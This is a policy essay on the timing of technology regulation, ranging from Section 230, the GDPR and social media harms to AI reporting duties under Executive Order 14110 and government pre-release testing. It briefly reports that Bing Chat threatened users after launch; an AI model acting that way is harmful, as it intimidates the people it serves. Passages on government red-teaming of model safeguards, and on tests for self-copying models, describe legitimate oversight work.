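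Section 230 applies to online services of any size, because it defines an interactive computer service as anything that lets multiple users reach a server. Congress wrote the protection with Prodigy in mind, which had two million subscribers, and it now covers Facebook, which has more than three billion users. The only duty it places on providers, which Congress added in 1998, is to tell customers that parental controls are available to buy. Large companies can afford to moderate content and defend lawsuits, yet they have the same protection as a hobbyist's discussion board, including in many disputes over harms that critics attribute to social media.

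Some technical choices had become entrenched even earlier. Each address in the internet's original system has 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers could see that these would run out, and in December 1995 they published a replacement, IPv6, with 128 digits and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses. But a device that uses only the old system cannot communicate directly with one that uses only the new, so a network that switched early had to run both and gained little until others followed. Engineers also found a way for many devices to share one old address, which relieved the immediate shortage and made the switch less urgent. In early 2025, fewer than half of Google's users connected through IPv6.

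Security had a similar history. Networks traditionally accepted one another's announcements about which addresses they could reach. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and mistakenly announced to networks elsewhere that it was the route to YouTube, and much of the world lost access to the site for about two hours. Engineers have developed ways to check such announcements, but thousands of separate networks have to adopt them.

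The policies of the 1990s cannot fairly be blamed for designs that engineers had chosen in the 1970s and 1980s. A regulator might also have made security worse. Leading cryptographers warned in 1997 that key recovery, the measure the White House favoured, would create new weaknesses. Still, the framework left technical standards mostly to private bodies, which could not make anyone pay for a transition.

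The clearest example of restraint lasting longer than its sponsors had intended is privacy. In 1997 the White House preferred to let industry regulate itself, but promised to "reevaluate this policy" if self-regulation failed. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission reported that only a fifth of sampled websites that collected personal data even partly followed all four of its basic privacy principles. A majority of its commissioners asked Congress to pass a privacy law.

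Congress protected children's data in 1998 and passed rules for particular industries, but it has never passed a general privacy law. In 2022 a House committee approved one by 53 votes to 2. The bill did not reach the floor, partly because Californian politicians feared it would preempt their state's stronger law. The long delay had created this new obstacle, because states had passed their own laws in the meantime and now had them to defend.

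### Europe's late attempt on privacy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a rough test of regulating late. The EU passed it in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018, after companies had been tracking people online for two decades. It requires a lawful basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's annual revenue, whichever is larger. The test is only rough because Europe already had a weaker data protection law from 1995.

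Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for purposes such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, their use of these vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. However, the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, because websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones.

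Concentration can rise even if no vendor gains a customer. Suppose one vendor serves 50 websites and its rivals together serve another 50. If the rivals lose 15 and the large vendor loses none, total use falls by 15% and the large vendor's share rises from 50% to about 59%. In an earlier version of the study, Johnson and colleagues traced the increase in concentration mainly to vendors that use personal data, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. The fall in vendor use was temporary.

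On phones, the GDPR seems to have changed even less. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig et al., 2021) compared nearly two million Android apps from the British app store before and after the law. It found limited change in tracking by outside companies, and a few large companies still did most of it. The comparison cannot show how much tracking would have grown without the GDPR, so the law may have had more effect than the figures suggest.

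The most alarming estimate of the costs comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a working paper on 4.1 million apps in Google's store between July 2016 and October 2019. They found that over a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and that the rate of new entry then fell by 47.2%. Their explanation uses a simple model. A developer cannot observe an app's true future revenue, ρ, but sees an estimate with an error, ε. Before the GDPR, the developer launches the app if

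ρ + ε > C₀

where C₀ is the cost of development. The law raises that cost to C₁ and reduces revenue by Δ, so the condition becomes

ρ + ε − Δ > C₁

Developers have to guess which apps will succeed, so some of the apps they abandon would have been hits. Consistent with this, the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the value they got from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

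Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it then carried out the first large purge in its store's ten-year history. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, about two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, a share only slightly larger than before.

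This objection seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps. A survey by Janßen and colleagues also points to a smaller effect. Of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, so the real effect may have been larger. The GDPR probably removed some useful apps, but nobody has reliably measured how many.

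Together, these studies suggest that a late law can impose real costs on small companies without changing the dominant business model much. Lateness may not be the only reason, because the fixed costs of compliance would favour large companies whenever the law was passed. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of this research, reports that most studies of the economic effects cover a single sector or type of company.

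### Why a shield is hard to withdraw

Congress gave online services the protection of Section 230 when the industry was small and few people objected. Anyone who wants to take it away now has to overcome some of the richest companies in the world, along with millions of people who use services built on it. By March 2024 Congress had amended Section 230 only twice. The one amendment that narrowed the protection, in 2018, allowed certain claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the final vote in Congress because it did not want to risk its other services. The same law created a new federal crime for running a website that promotes prostitution, but the Government Accountability Office found that by March 2021 prosecutors had charged that crime in only one case.

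Broader proposals have failed. The Office of Senator Warner published a version of Section 230 that would remove protection where a service had accepted payment to carry the speech, and would require the service to prove that the protection applied. Reformers disagree about whether companies should remove more material or less. Full repeal might help the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and moderators that a new rival cannot.

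Congress could have avoided some of this in 1996 by giving the shield an expiry date or limiting it to small services. With an expiry date, supporters would at least have had to win a new vote to keep it.

Section 230 may not cover generative AI at all. It protects a service from liability for other people's information, but it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the material as a content provider. A chatbot generates its own answers, so its developer may well count as a provider of them. In June 2023 two senators introduced a bill to exclude generative AI explicitly, but Congress did not pass it. AI companies therefore had no clear immunity in 2023, and lawmakers could still decide what to hold them liable for without first removing a protection.

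## Regret over social media as an argument for early AI rules

When senators questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI on 16 May 2023, several of them wanted to regulate AI early because they thought Congress had left social media too late. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, a record of the hearing for the website Tech Policy Press, has similar remarks from both parties and from a witness:

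- Dick Durbin recalled that the government had given the young platforms "some breathing space", and he was unhappy with the outcome.
- Chris Coons said Congress could not afford to be as late again, because generative AI would have far larger consequences.
- Lindsey Graham gave the example of a mother who complains three times that someone is using an app to bully her child. The company does nothing, the child kills herself, and the family cannot sue.
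- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, said that with social media "many unfortunate decisions got locked in".

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, had made the argument at greater length two months earlier. Harris told the podcast The Great Simplification, in *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), that people inside AI companies had called them both in January 2023. In another interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he recalled wondering why the callers needed him when others had worked on AI governance for a decade. He concluded that those people's papers were not turning into policy. He and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people in AI and turned what they heard into a talk, "The AI Dilemma". More than 1.6 million people had watched it on YouTube by the time of a later Center for Humane Technology podcast episode.

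Harris called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, because a simple algorithm chose what each person would see next. According to The Singju Post's transcript of the talk, he said companies had raced for people's attention until elections, journalism and teenagers' friendships all depended on the platforms, which made the platforms very hard to regulate. He wanted to deal with the new AI models "before it becomes entangled in our society", a process Collingridge called entrenchment. The historian Yuval Harari joined Harris and Raskin in a newspaper essay that month, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They wrote that the time to reckon with AI was before politics, the economy and daily life came to depend on it.

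Put formally, the argument has four premises:

1. People could foresee the harm that social media would do.
2. Governments could have acted on it at the time.
3. Waiting made action harder.
4. AI is like social media in these respects.

If all four are true, governments have a good reason to regulate AI early.

### What people foresaw

American politicians worried about social media from the start, but mainly about strangers who might prey on children. In July 2006 the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 for a bill that would have made many schools and libraries block social networking sites, but the Senate never passed it. In 2008 MySpace, then the largest network, and 49 state attorneys general agreed to have a task force study age checks and other safeguards. The task force reported that children most often faced bullying and harassment, usually from other children, and that no single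 technology would keep them safe.

Doctors raised concerns about mental health a little later. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned of "Facebook depression" in teenagers who spent a lot of time on social media sites, but it had little evidence that the sites were the cause. Much as with the Lords in 1908, people had noticed real problems, but the harm that later dominated the debate was still mostly a guess.

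Even the people who made the argument in 2023 did not quite claim that anyone had foreseen the damage. Harris told his audience that engineers had simply tried to maximise engagement, and that YouTube's staff did not know their recommendations would lead people into fringe groups. In the Marketplace interview *What do generative AI and social media have in common*, Nathan Sanders, who has written several essays on the lessons of social media for AI, agreed with the interviewer that many of social media's harms had been harder to imagine at the beginning.

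In a 2025 interview, also transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris gave a better defence of foresight. He said that anyone who knows the incentives behind a technology can know something about where it is heading. A company that sells attention will predictably look for more of it. But a legislator who knew this in 2008 could not have inferred from it whether teenagers would become depressed, or how many.

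### When the evidence arrived

Facebook's early growth created an unusually good test of its effects. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before it admitted the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey. Their method, in its simplest form, compares two changes:

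effect = (change at colleges that gained Facebook) − (change at colleges still without it)

Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook's arrival at colleges raised the share of students with severe depression by about 7% and the share with an anxiety disorder by about 20%. The most likely reason was that students compared themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook reached selective colleges first, but the study compared changes in mental health, so constant differences between colleges don't affect the estimate. The estimate would still be wrong if students' mental health at the early colleges had been worsening for some other reason, but the researchers found no sign of this before Facebook arrived.

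This result appeared in 2022 but used survey responses that students had given by 2008. Anyone with the survey and the list of dates, which Facebook had all along, could have done much of the analysis ten years earlier.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to give it up for four weeks. Among those who wanted less than $102, they paid a randomly chosen group to leave and compared them with the rest. Those who left gained about an hour a day and became less polarised, but they also knew less about the news.

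Before the 2020 election, a larger team of academics and Meta researchers ran a similar test with nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users. Some stayed off for six weeks and others for only the first week.

| What changed | Who took part | Effect on mental health or mood, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook arrived at a college, 2004–2006 | Students | 0.085 worse |
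| People left Facebook for four weeks, 2018 | Adults | 0.09 better |
| People left Facebook for six weeks, 2020 | Adults | 0.060 better |
| People left Instagram for six weeks, 2020 | Adults | 0.041 better |

These effects are small for an individual. A change of 0.085 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Small changes can still matter when they affect enough people. Suppose that 10% of a population of 20 million are seriously depressed, and everyone's score worsens by 0.085 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the seriously depressed share rises to about 11.6%, adding roughly 300,000 people.

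None of these studies focused on minors, the group lawmakers worry about most. The college students were mostly adults, and they used a website with no "like" button and no phone app. The experiments recruited adults who were willing to leave social media for a modest payment while their friends stayed.

Less evidence supports the claim that social media damaged politics. At the hearing Coons spoke of its "demonstrably harmful impacts" on recent elections. Two months later, academics working with Meta published several experiments from the 2020 campaign. Andrew Guess and colleagues showed some Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first, instead of those the algorithm ranked highest. Over three months these users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third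 in the feeds of some 23,000 Facebook users, and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

Critics pointed out in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed was better than usual during the comparison. A three-month comparison during one campaign also can't measure how fifteen years of social media affected a country. Nobody had demonstrated that Coons was right, though he may have been.

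### The dispute over teenagers

In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, so a teenager whose use is one standard deviation above average would report well-being about 0.06 standard deviations below average. That figure is no larger than most of those in the experiments, and it may not reflect cause and effect. The psychologist Candice Odgers argues that teenagers who are already unhappy may use social media more.

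Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied that Orben and Przybylski had combined social media with television and other screens, and girls with boys. When Twenge and colleagues looked only at girls and social media, they found a correlation of roughly 0.2, several times as large as Orben and Przybylski's. This answers the objection that the association is small, but the causation could still run in the direction Odgers describes.

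The two sides also interpret the experiments differently. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of them in 2024 and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed studies lasting a day or so, when people may miss their phones, with studies lasting several weeks, which more often found an improvement.

Official bodies disagreed partly because they asked for different kinds of proof. A week after the Senate hearing, the US Surgeon General warned that nobody could yet conclude social media was sufficiently safe for children. In December 2023, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the research did not show social media changing adolescent health across the population. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns proof of safety and the second concerns proof of harm. The Center for AI Policy,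 in *Congress Should Not Repeat Social Media Mistakes in an AI World*, calls social media a mistake to learn from but acknowledges that researchers are still studying how it harms people.

Companies held some of the missing information. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research in which the company's researchers had written on one slide that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. The company objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because they had neither the data nor a right to see it.

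By about 2021 there was enough evidence to justify modest precautions, such as quieter notifications at night and data access for researchers, which would do little damage if the sceptics turned out to be right. The case for keeping all children off social media was weaker then, and it still depends heavily on how one weighs uncertain harm against the loss of something many teenagers value.

### A rule for 2008 or 2012

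The obvious rule for social media was a higher minimum age. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 already required websites to get parental consent before collecting data from children under 13, and Facebook responded by barring children that young. In 2011 danah boyd and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 American parents. More than half of those with a 12-year-old said the child had a Facebook account, and most parents who knew when their child joined had helped create the account. Raising the minimum age to 16 without reliable age checks would have encouraged more children to lie about their age.

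Congress would also have had to defend a strict limit in court. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the research showed correlation, not causation. The evidence of harm from social media was no stronger in 2012.

An early rule about particular features would have been difficult to write. States now complain about endless feeds, notifications and "like" counts. Facebook introduced its "like" button in 2009, and Instagram began ordering its feed by algorithm in 2016. A law written in 2008 to stop predators on MySpace would not have covered most of this, much as the rules for digital tape recorders did not cover computers.

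Congress could more usefully have required large platforms to share data with independent researchers and to disclose what their own studies of children found. Legislators could have done this without guessing which features or harms would matter. These requirements might have led to the college study and Haugen's disclosures several years earlier, though they would not have protected anyone by themselves. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar was still promoting a bill to open platforms' data to researchers.

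So governments could have acted earlier, but the rules proposed at the time would have addressed only part of the harm people now allege.

### What waiting made harder

Social media is hard to leave because other people stay. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. On average, college students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to give it up. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. Many students seem to have been using products they would rather nobody used. A rule made in 2008 would have come when fewer people were in that position.

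Regulators let other opportunities pass. In August 2012 the Federal Trade Commission let Facebook buy Instagram. The agency sued over the purchase in December 2020 and lost in November 2025, when a judge found it had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly. TikTok had grown into a serious rival while the government waited.

In Congress, waiting produced a large majority for action, but it also left the industry better able to resist. Durbin told the hearing that his committee had just unanimously approved four child safety bills, after a wait of almost two decades. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have given platforms a duty of care towards minors, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended.

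Australia moved much faster once it decided to act. In November 2024 its parliament passed a law setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, about a week after the government introduced the bill, and the law took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms can be fined up to A$49.5 million if they don't take reasonable steps to keep younger children from having accounts, but children and parents face no penalty. By mid-January 2026 companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 16.

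This is good evidence that a government can impose a strict rule on an entrenched technology, but it doesn't yet show that the rule helps. Children can open new accounts with a false age, and those whose accounts are closed may not sleep better or feel less anxious. The regulator planned to follow young people for more than two years to find out.

### Courts as late control

In 2023, 29 American states jointly sued Meta, accusing it of designing features to addict children and hiding the risks. As CBS News reports in *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion*, they also accused it of breaking COPPA by collecting young children's data. Suing over the apps' design rather than users' posts helped the states avoid Section 230. A trial began in Oakland, California, in August 2026, and Meta settled on 26 August, in the trial's second week.

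Reports of the settlement amount differ mostly because they count different things. *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (Outlook India, 2026) puts the whole package at up to $18 billion, of which $12.7 billion is certain and $5.3 billion depends on Meta's rivals. The package includes $1 billion for Texas, which announced its own settlement, so *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives $17 billion for the other 47 states. *Meta Settles State Lawsuits Over Facebook, Instagram Child Addiction Claims* (International Business Times) reports slightly different figures from the District of Columbia's attorney general, who gave a minimum of $12.1 billion and a maximum of $17.1 billion.

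If the court approves the deal, Meta will pay over ten years and change its apps for minors:

- a two-hour daily limit, with pauses
- a block on feeds at night
- no push notifications during school hours
- limits on features such as "like" counts that invite comparison
- an independent auditor, who will check whether Meta carries out the changes and whether they work

Meta will pay the conditional $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar protections and make comparable payments. This gives the states a reason to pursue the whole industry, so that teenagers do not simply move to another app. The auditor also gives the states a chance to notice if the changes fail, which Collingridge would have approved of.

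Spread over ten years, the $17 billion comes to less than 1% a year of Meta's 2025 revenue, which The Korea Times puts at $201 billion. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms too weak. New Mexico had already won its own case. A jury there found thousands of violations, worth $375 million in penalties, and a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and limit minors to 90 hours a month, according to *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* from Boston 25 News. In Los Angeles, another jury found Meta and YouTube liable for one user's addiction and awarded $6 million.

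Late control has therefore worked in the sense that courts and state officials can change a huge company's product without a new federal law. They relied on general consumer protection law and on COPPA, which Congress passed before Facebook existed. But Meta denied the states' allegations, and because the Oakland case settled, the court made no finding on whether Meta's apps caused the harm. The delay was also long enough that someone who joined Facebook at 13 in 2010 was about 29 when Meta settled. How much the delay matters depends on the size of the harm, which is disputed, but payments to states cannot undo any harm those users suffered as teenagers.

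### How far AI resembles social media

Altman rejected the comparison at the hearing, telling Klobuchar, "This is not social media," and arguing that a person uses ChatGPT alone and can check or change what it produces. He also said that OpenAI did not depend on advertising and was so short of processors that it would prefer that people used its products less. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertisements, Altman answered, "I wouldn't say never." In January 2026 the company announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT.

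Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier had predicted this kind of convergence in a 2024 essay. Sanders says in *Let's not make the same mistakes with AI* that AI shares five attributes through which social media harmed society: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. The comparison is strongest for chatbots that companies sell to the public, especially to children. Senator Jon Ossoff warned Altman about this, and the New Mexico judge's order restricts Meta's AI chatbots as well as its feeds.

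The argument from regret over social media is much weaker when applied to the dangers behind the 2023 proposals to license frontier models. Social media may have done gradual harm to a great many people, and researchers could look for it by comparing colleges or paying volunteers to stop using it. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, one event could do most of the damage, and no such study would give a warning. That is a reason to prepare earlier for AI than anyone needed to for Facebook, but it depends on the nature of the danger and is not strengthened by regret over Instagram.

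Altman also argued that releasing systems gradually gives society time to learn about them while they are weak. Facebook also spread in stages, which produced excellent evidence, but nobody published an analysis of that evidence until Facebook had billions of users. Gradual release helps only if someone outside the company can study the results and has the power to respond.

Regret was a powerful political motive. Axios, in *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023), listed "social media regrets" first among the themes of the hearing. Carlton and Neikrie (2023), in *To Move Forward with AI*, thought the same sentiment underlay the agreement between the parties. It helps explain why Congress was questioning AI companies six months after ChatGPT appeared. But regret gave senators no basis for choosing a rule, and they disagreed. Graham wanted a licensing agency, while Josh Hawley thought that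 companies usually capture agencies and preferred to let people sue. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to suppose that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it enthusiastically anyway.

The history of social media is better evidence about institutions than about AI. A June 2026 column in The Irish Times, reprinted from the Financial Times, cited "terrible experience with social media" as a reason not to rely on the self-restraint of AI's creators. That inference is fair because AI companies, like social media companies, compete for users and know more about their products than anyone else does. Congress had no right to see Facebook's research on teenagers in 2012, and in May 2023 it had no general right to see the results of AI companies' safety tests.

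## Reporting duties and government testing as an answer to uncertainty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, five months after the Senate hearing. Section 4.2 required AI companies to tell the Commerce Department what they were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found, which gave the US government some of the information it had lacked. The section did not limit what companies could train or release. Much of its appeal was that officials could adopt it without first knowing how dangerous the models were.

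### Who had to report, and what

The order (Federal Register, 2023) dealt with "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that did well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples largely matched those in the 2023 white paper, but it added radiological and nuclear weapons and left out disinformation. A model counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

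This definition was circular in the same way as the white paper's, so the order set numerical thresholds. They applied until the Secretary of Commerce chose others, and the order required the secretary to update them regularly.

| What triggered a report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Training a general model | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations |
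| Owning or acquiring a computing cluster | Machines in one data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second |

The cluster threshold fits the one for general models quite well. At its theoretical maximum, a cluster that just met the threshold would complete 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds

or about 12 days. Real training might achieve 40% of the maximum, which makes it about a month. The cluster reports would therefore have shown officials who could train a reportable model in a month or so, before anyone began.

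A company that was developing such a model, or showed an intent to, had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training, including how it protected that work from intruders
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were protecting them
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the results

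The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, was supposed to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events, and models that copy themselves. This interim wording covered only tests that a company had chosen to run, so a company that ran none would have had little to report. A paper from the Mercatus Center nonetheless describes section 4.2 as imposing both testing and reporting.

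Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

### A law about military supply

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act allows a president to demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial beside the cost of a $100 million training run, but the prison term might do more to deter executives.

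Because of this legal basis, the Commerce Department had to present AI safety as a question of military supply. In its draft rule (Federal Register, 2024), it argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software increasingly use AI models, so the government must know whether the models are reliable and secure. This is a reasonable argument for asking about reliability, but a less convincing one for asking whether a chatbot could help a terrorist. Winter and Bullock note that some conservatives objected to this use of the Act.

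### What the 2024 draft would have added

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), best known for export controls, sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. In September it proposed making the reports regular and permanent. In BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, the official in charge, said the rule would help the government understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems.

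The draft set out a procedure:

1. Every quarter, a company emails BIS if it has crossed a threshold or plans to within six months.
2. BIS sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. If BIS wants clarification, the company has seven.
4. A company with nothing new to report confirms this for seven quarters and can then stop.

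BIS added a fourth subject, "other information" about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. It presented this as a requirement of the order, although the order lists only the other three. The addition would have let officials ask about dangers that nobody had thought of in 2023, which is useful when little is known about the risks, but it left companies unsure how much they might have to disclose.

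BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight working weeks. Winter and Bullock describe the burden as roughly five companies sending one email every few months, but this leaves out the time needed to answer the questions. Still, at $200 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost the industry only $1 million a year.

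The draft never became a final rule, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials had the answers to the 2024 survey, but no continuing duty to report replaced it.

### Testing by agreement

Britain instead founded the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 so that the government could test models itself. The institute had no legal right to access models. Leading companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit that governments should test models before release, but reports the following spring suggested that most had not yet given the institute pre-release access.

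The United States founded its own institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to get around its safeguards. They published their findings in November, four weeks after the release, so officials could learn about problems before the model came out but the public could not.

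Government testers later gained deeper access. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), British testers had been attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse every week since May 2025, using tools that the public never sees. They tested GPT-5 and OpenAI's Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. Weekly testing lets a company fix a weakness and have the testers try again, which is close to the monitoring Collingridge wanted. It also produces better evidence than a quarterly form, because officials can check a company's claims for themselves.

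Neither institute could stop a release. They could report their findings to the company, and perhaps publish them, but the company decided what to do. A US executive order of June 2026 kept release decisions with companies. It gives the government limited early access to some frontier models but explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier outline would have given officials 90 days with each model, longer than the final version allows. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the oversight as voluntary.

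Access by agreement can be quick to arrange and easy to adjust, but a company that dislikes the results can offer less next time. Britain's Labour government said in 2024 that it would seek binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. It has not introduced a frontier AI bill, and its AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed none. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law.

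### Ignorance as a reason to act

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments make strong evidence harder to obtain when they demand it before adopting any rule. This is a stronger case for reporting duties than treating them as a compromise for governments that aren't ready to regulate.

Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how its decisions had led to it. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, and many have worked for the companies or taken funding from them. Disasters can follow repeated success, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights. A government that relied only on existing evidence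 would therefore neglect some risks, and companies would not have to supply the missing evidence.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce evidence and usually cost companies much less.

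They list 15 goals that would produce more evidence, which fall roughly into four groups:

- Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks.
- Developers would register their frontier models and document each model's intended uses, security, computing resources and shutdown procedures.
- Developers would assess risks themselves, have outsiders assess them too, publish plans to reduce them, and monitor models after release.
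- Companies would report serious incidents, label AI-generated content and make redacted documents public. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors.

By their count in February 2025, Britain had achieved only one of the 15, because it had an institute.

The distinction between process and substance is useful, but some of these goals restrict companies more than a nutrition label would. An outside assessment takes time and could delay a release. Letting courts compare documents could turn the most careful company's practice into a standard for everyone. Casper and colleagues want this to happen, and it may well be a good idea, but a company would have reason to see it as a substantive requirement.

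The disagreement is also narrower than their title suggests. They criticise Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who had called for "science- and evidence-based AI policy", and complain that five of the 17 did not disclose ties to industry. But Bommasani and his co-authors wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. These would include a licensing requirement but probably not a quarterly reporting requirement, so the two groups could support many of the same rules.

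### Building capacity before restrictions

Winter and Bullock call their strategy of preparing now and restricting little "radical optionality". Its aim is to preserve option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Their case has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
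2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage them.
3. Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such large effects and military uses.
4. They will need years to build the institutions for it.

The argument about timing depends on the fourth assumption, because a government that could hire experts and set up secure testing within weeks would lose little by waiting. The British institute's slow start suggests that Winter and Bullock are right, since it still had to negotiate access after it had money, staff and the companies' public promises.

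Under their programme, companies would first publish what they safely could and report more sensitive details to the government in confidence. Auditors would later check both. Congress would protect employees who report serious dangers, establish CAISI in law and give it more money. Agencies, not Congress, would define "frontier model" because they can revise the definition faster. The government would also write voluntary security standards for AI companies, share test results with allies, and recruit a "reserve corps" of private experts for emergencies. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided on a federal approach.

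Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on such measures, even if there is a 95% chance that the money will achieve nothing. At those odds, a $1 billion programme breaks even if success would be worth $20 billion, which is far less than the value of an industrial revolution. The arithmetic is correct, but almost any proposal with a small chance of helping would pass this test. The argument supports larger budgets but gives no guidance on how to spend them, and several agencies cannot all hire the same few experts.

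### What reports cannot do

Officials who learn about a danger may have no power to stop it, as Anderljung and Korinek warned in 2023. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because a government could abuse them. They cite a dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which they believe officials used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation.

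The concern about abuse is reasonable, but Congress might not act in time if a frightening report showed that a restriction was necessary. Winter and Bullock, who oppose an early ban on state laws, stress how rarely Congress legislates and count only 27 bills that became law in 2023. The same difficulty would delay the restriction, and if it took years to pass, it would come too late for a danger that arrived in months.

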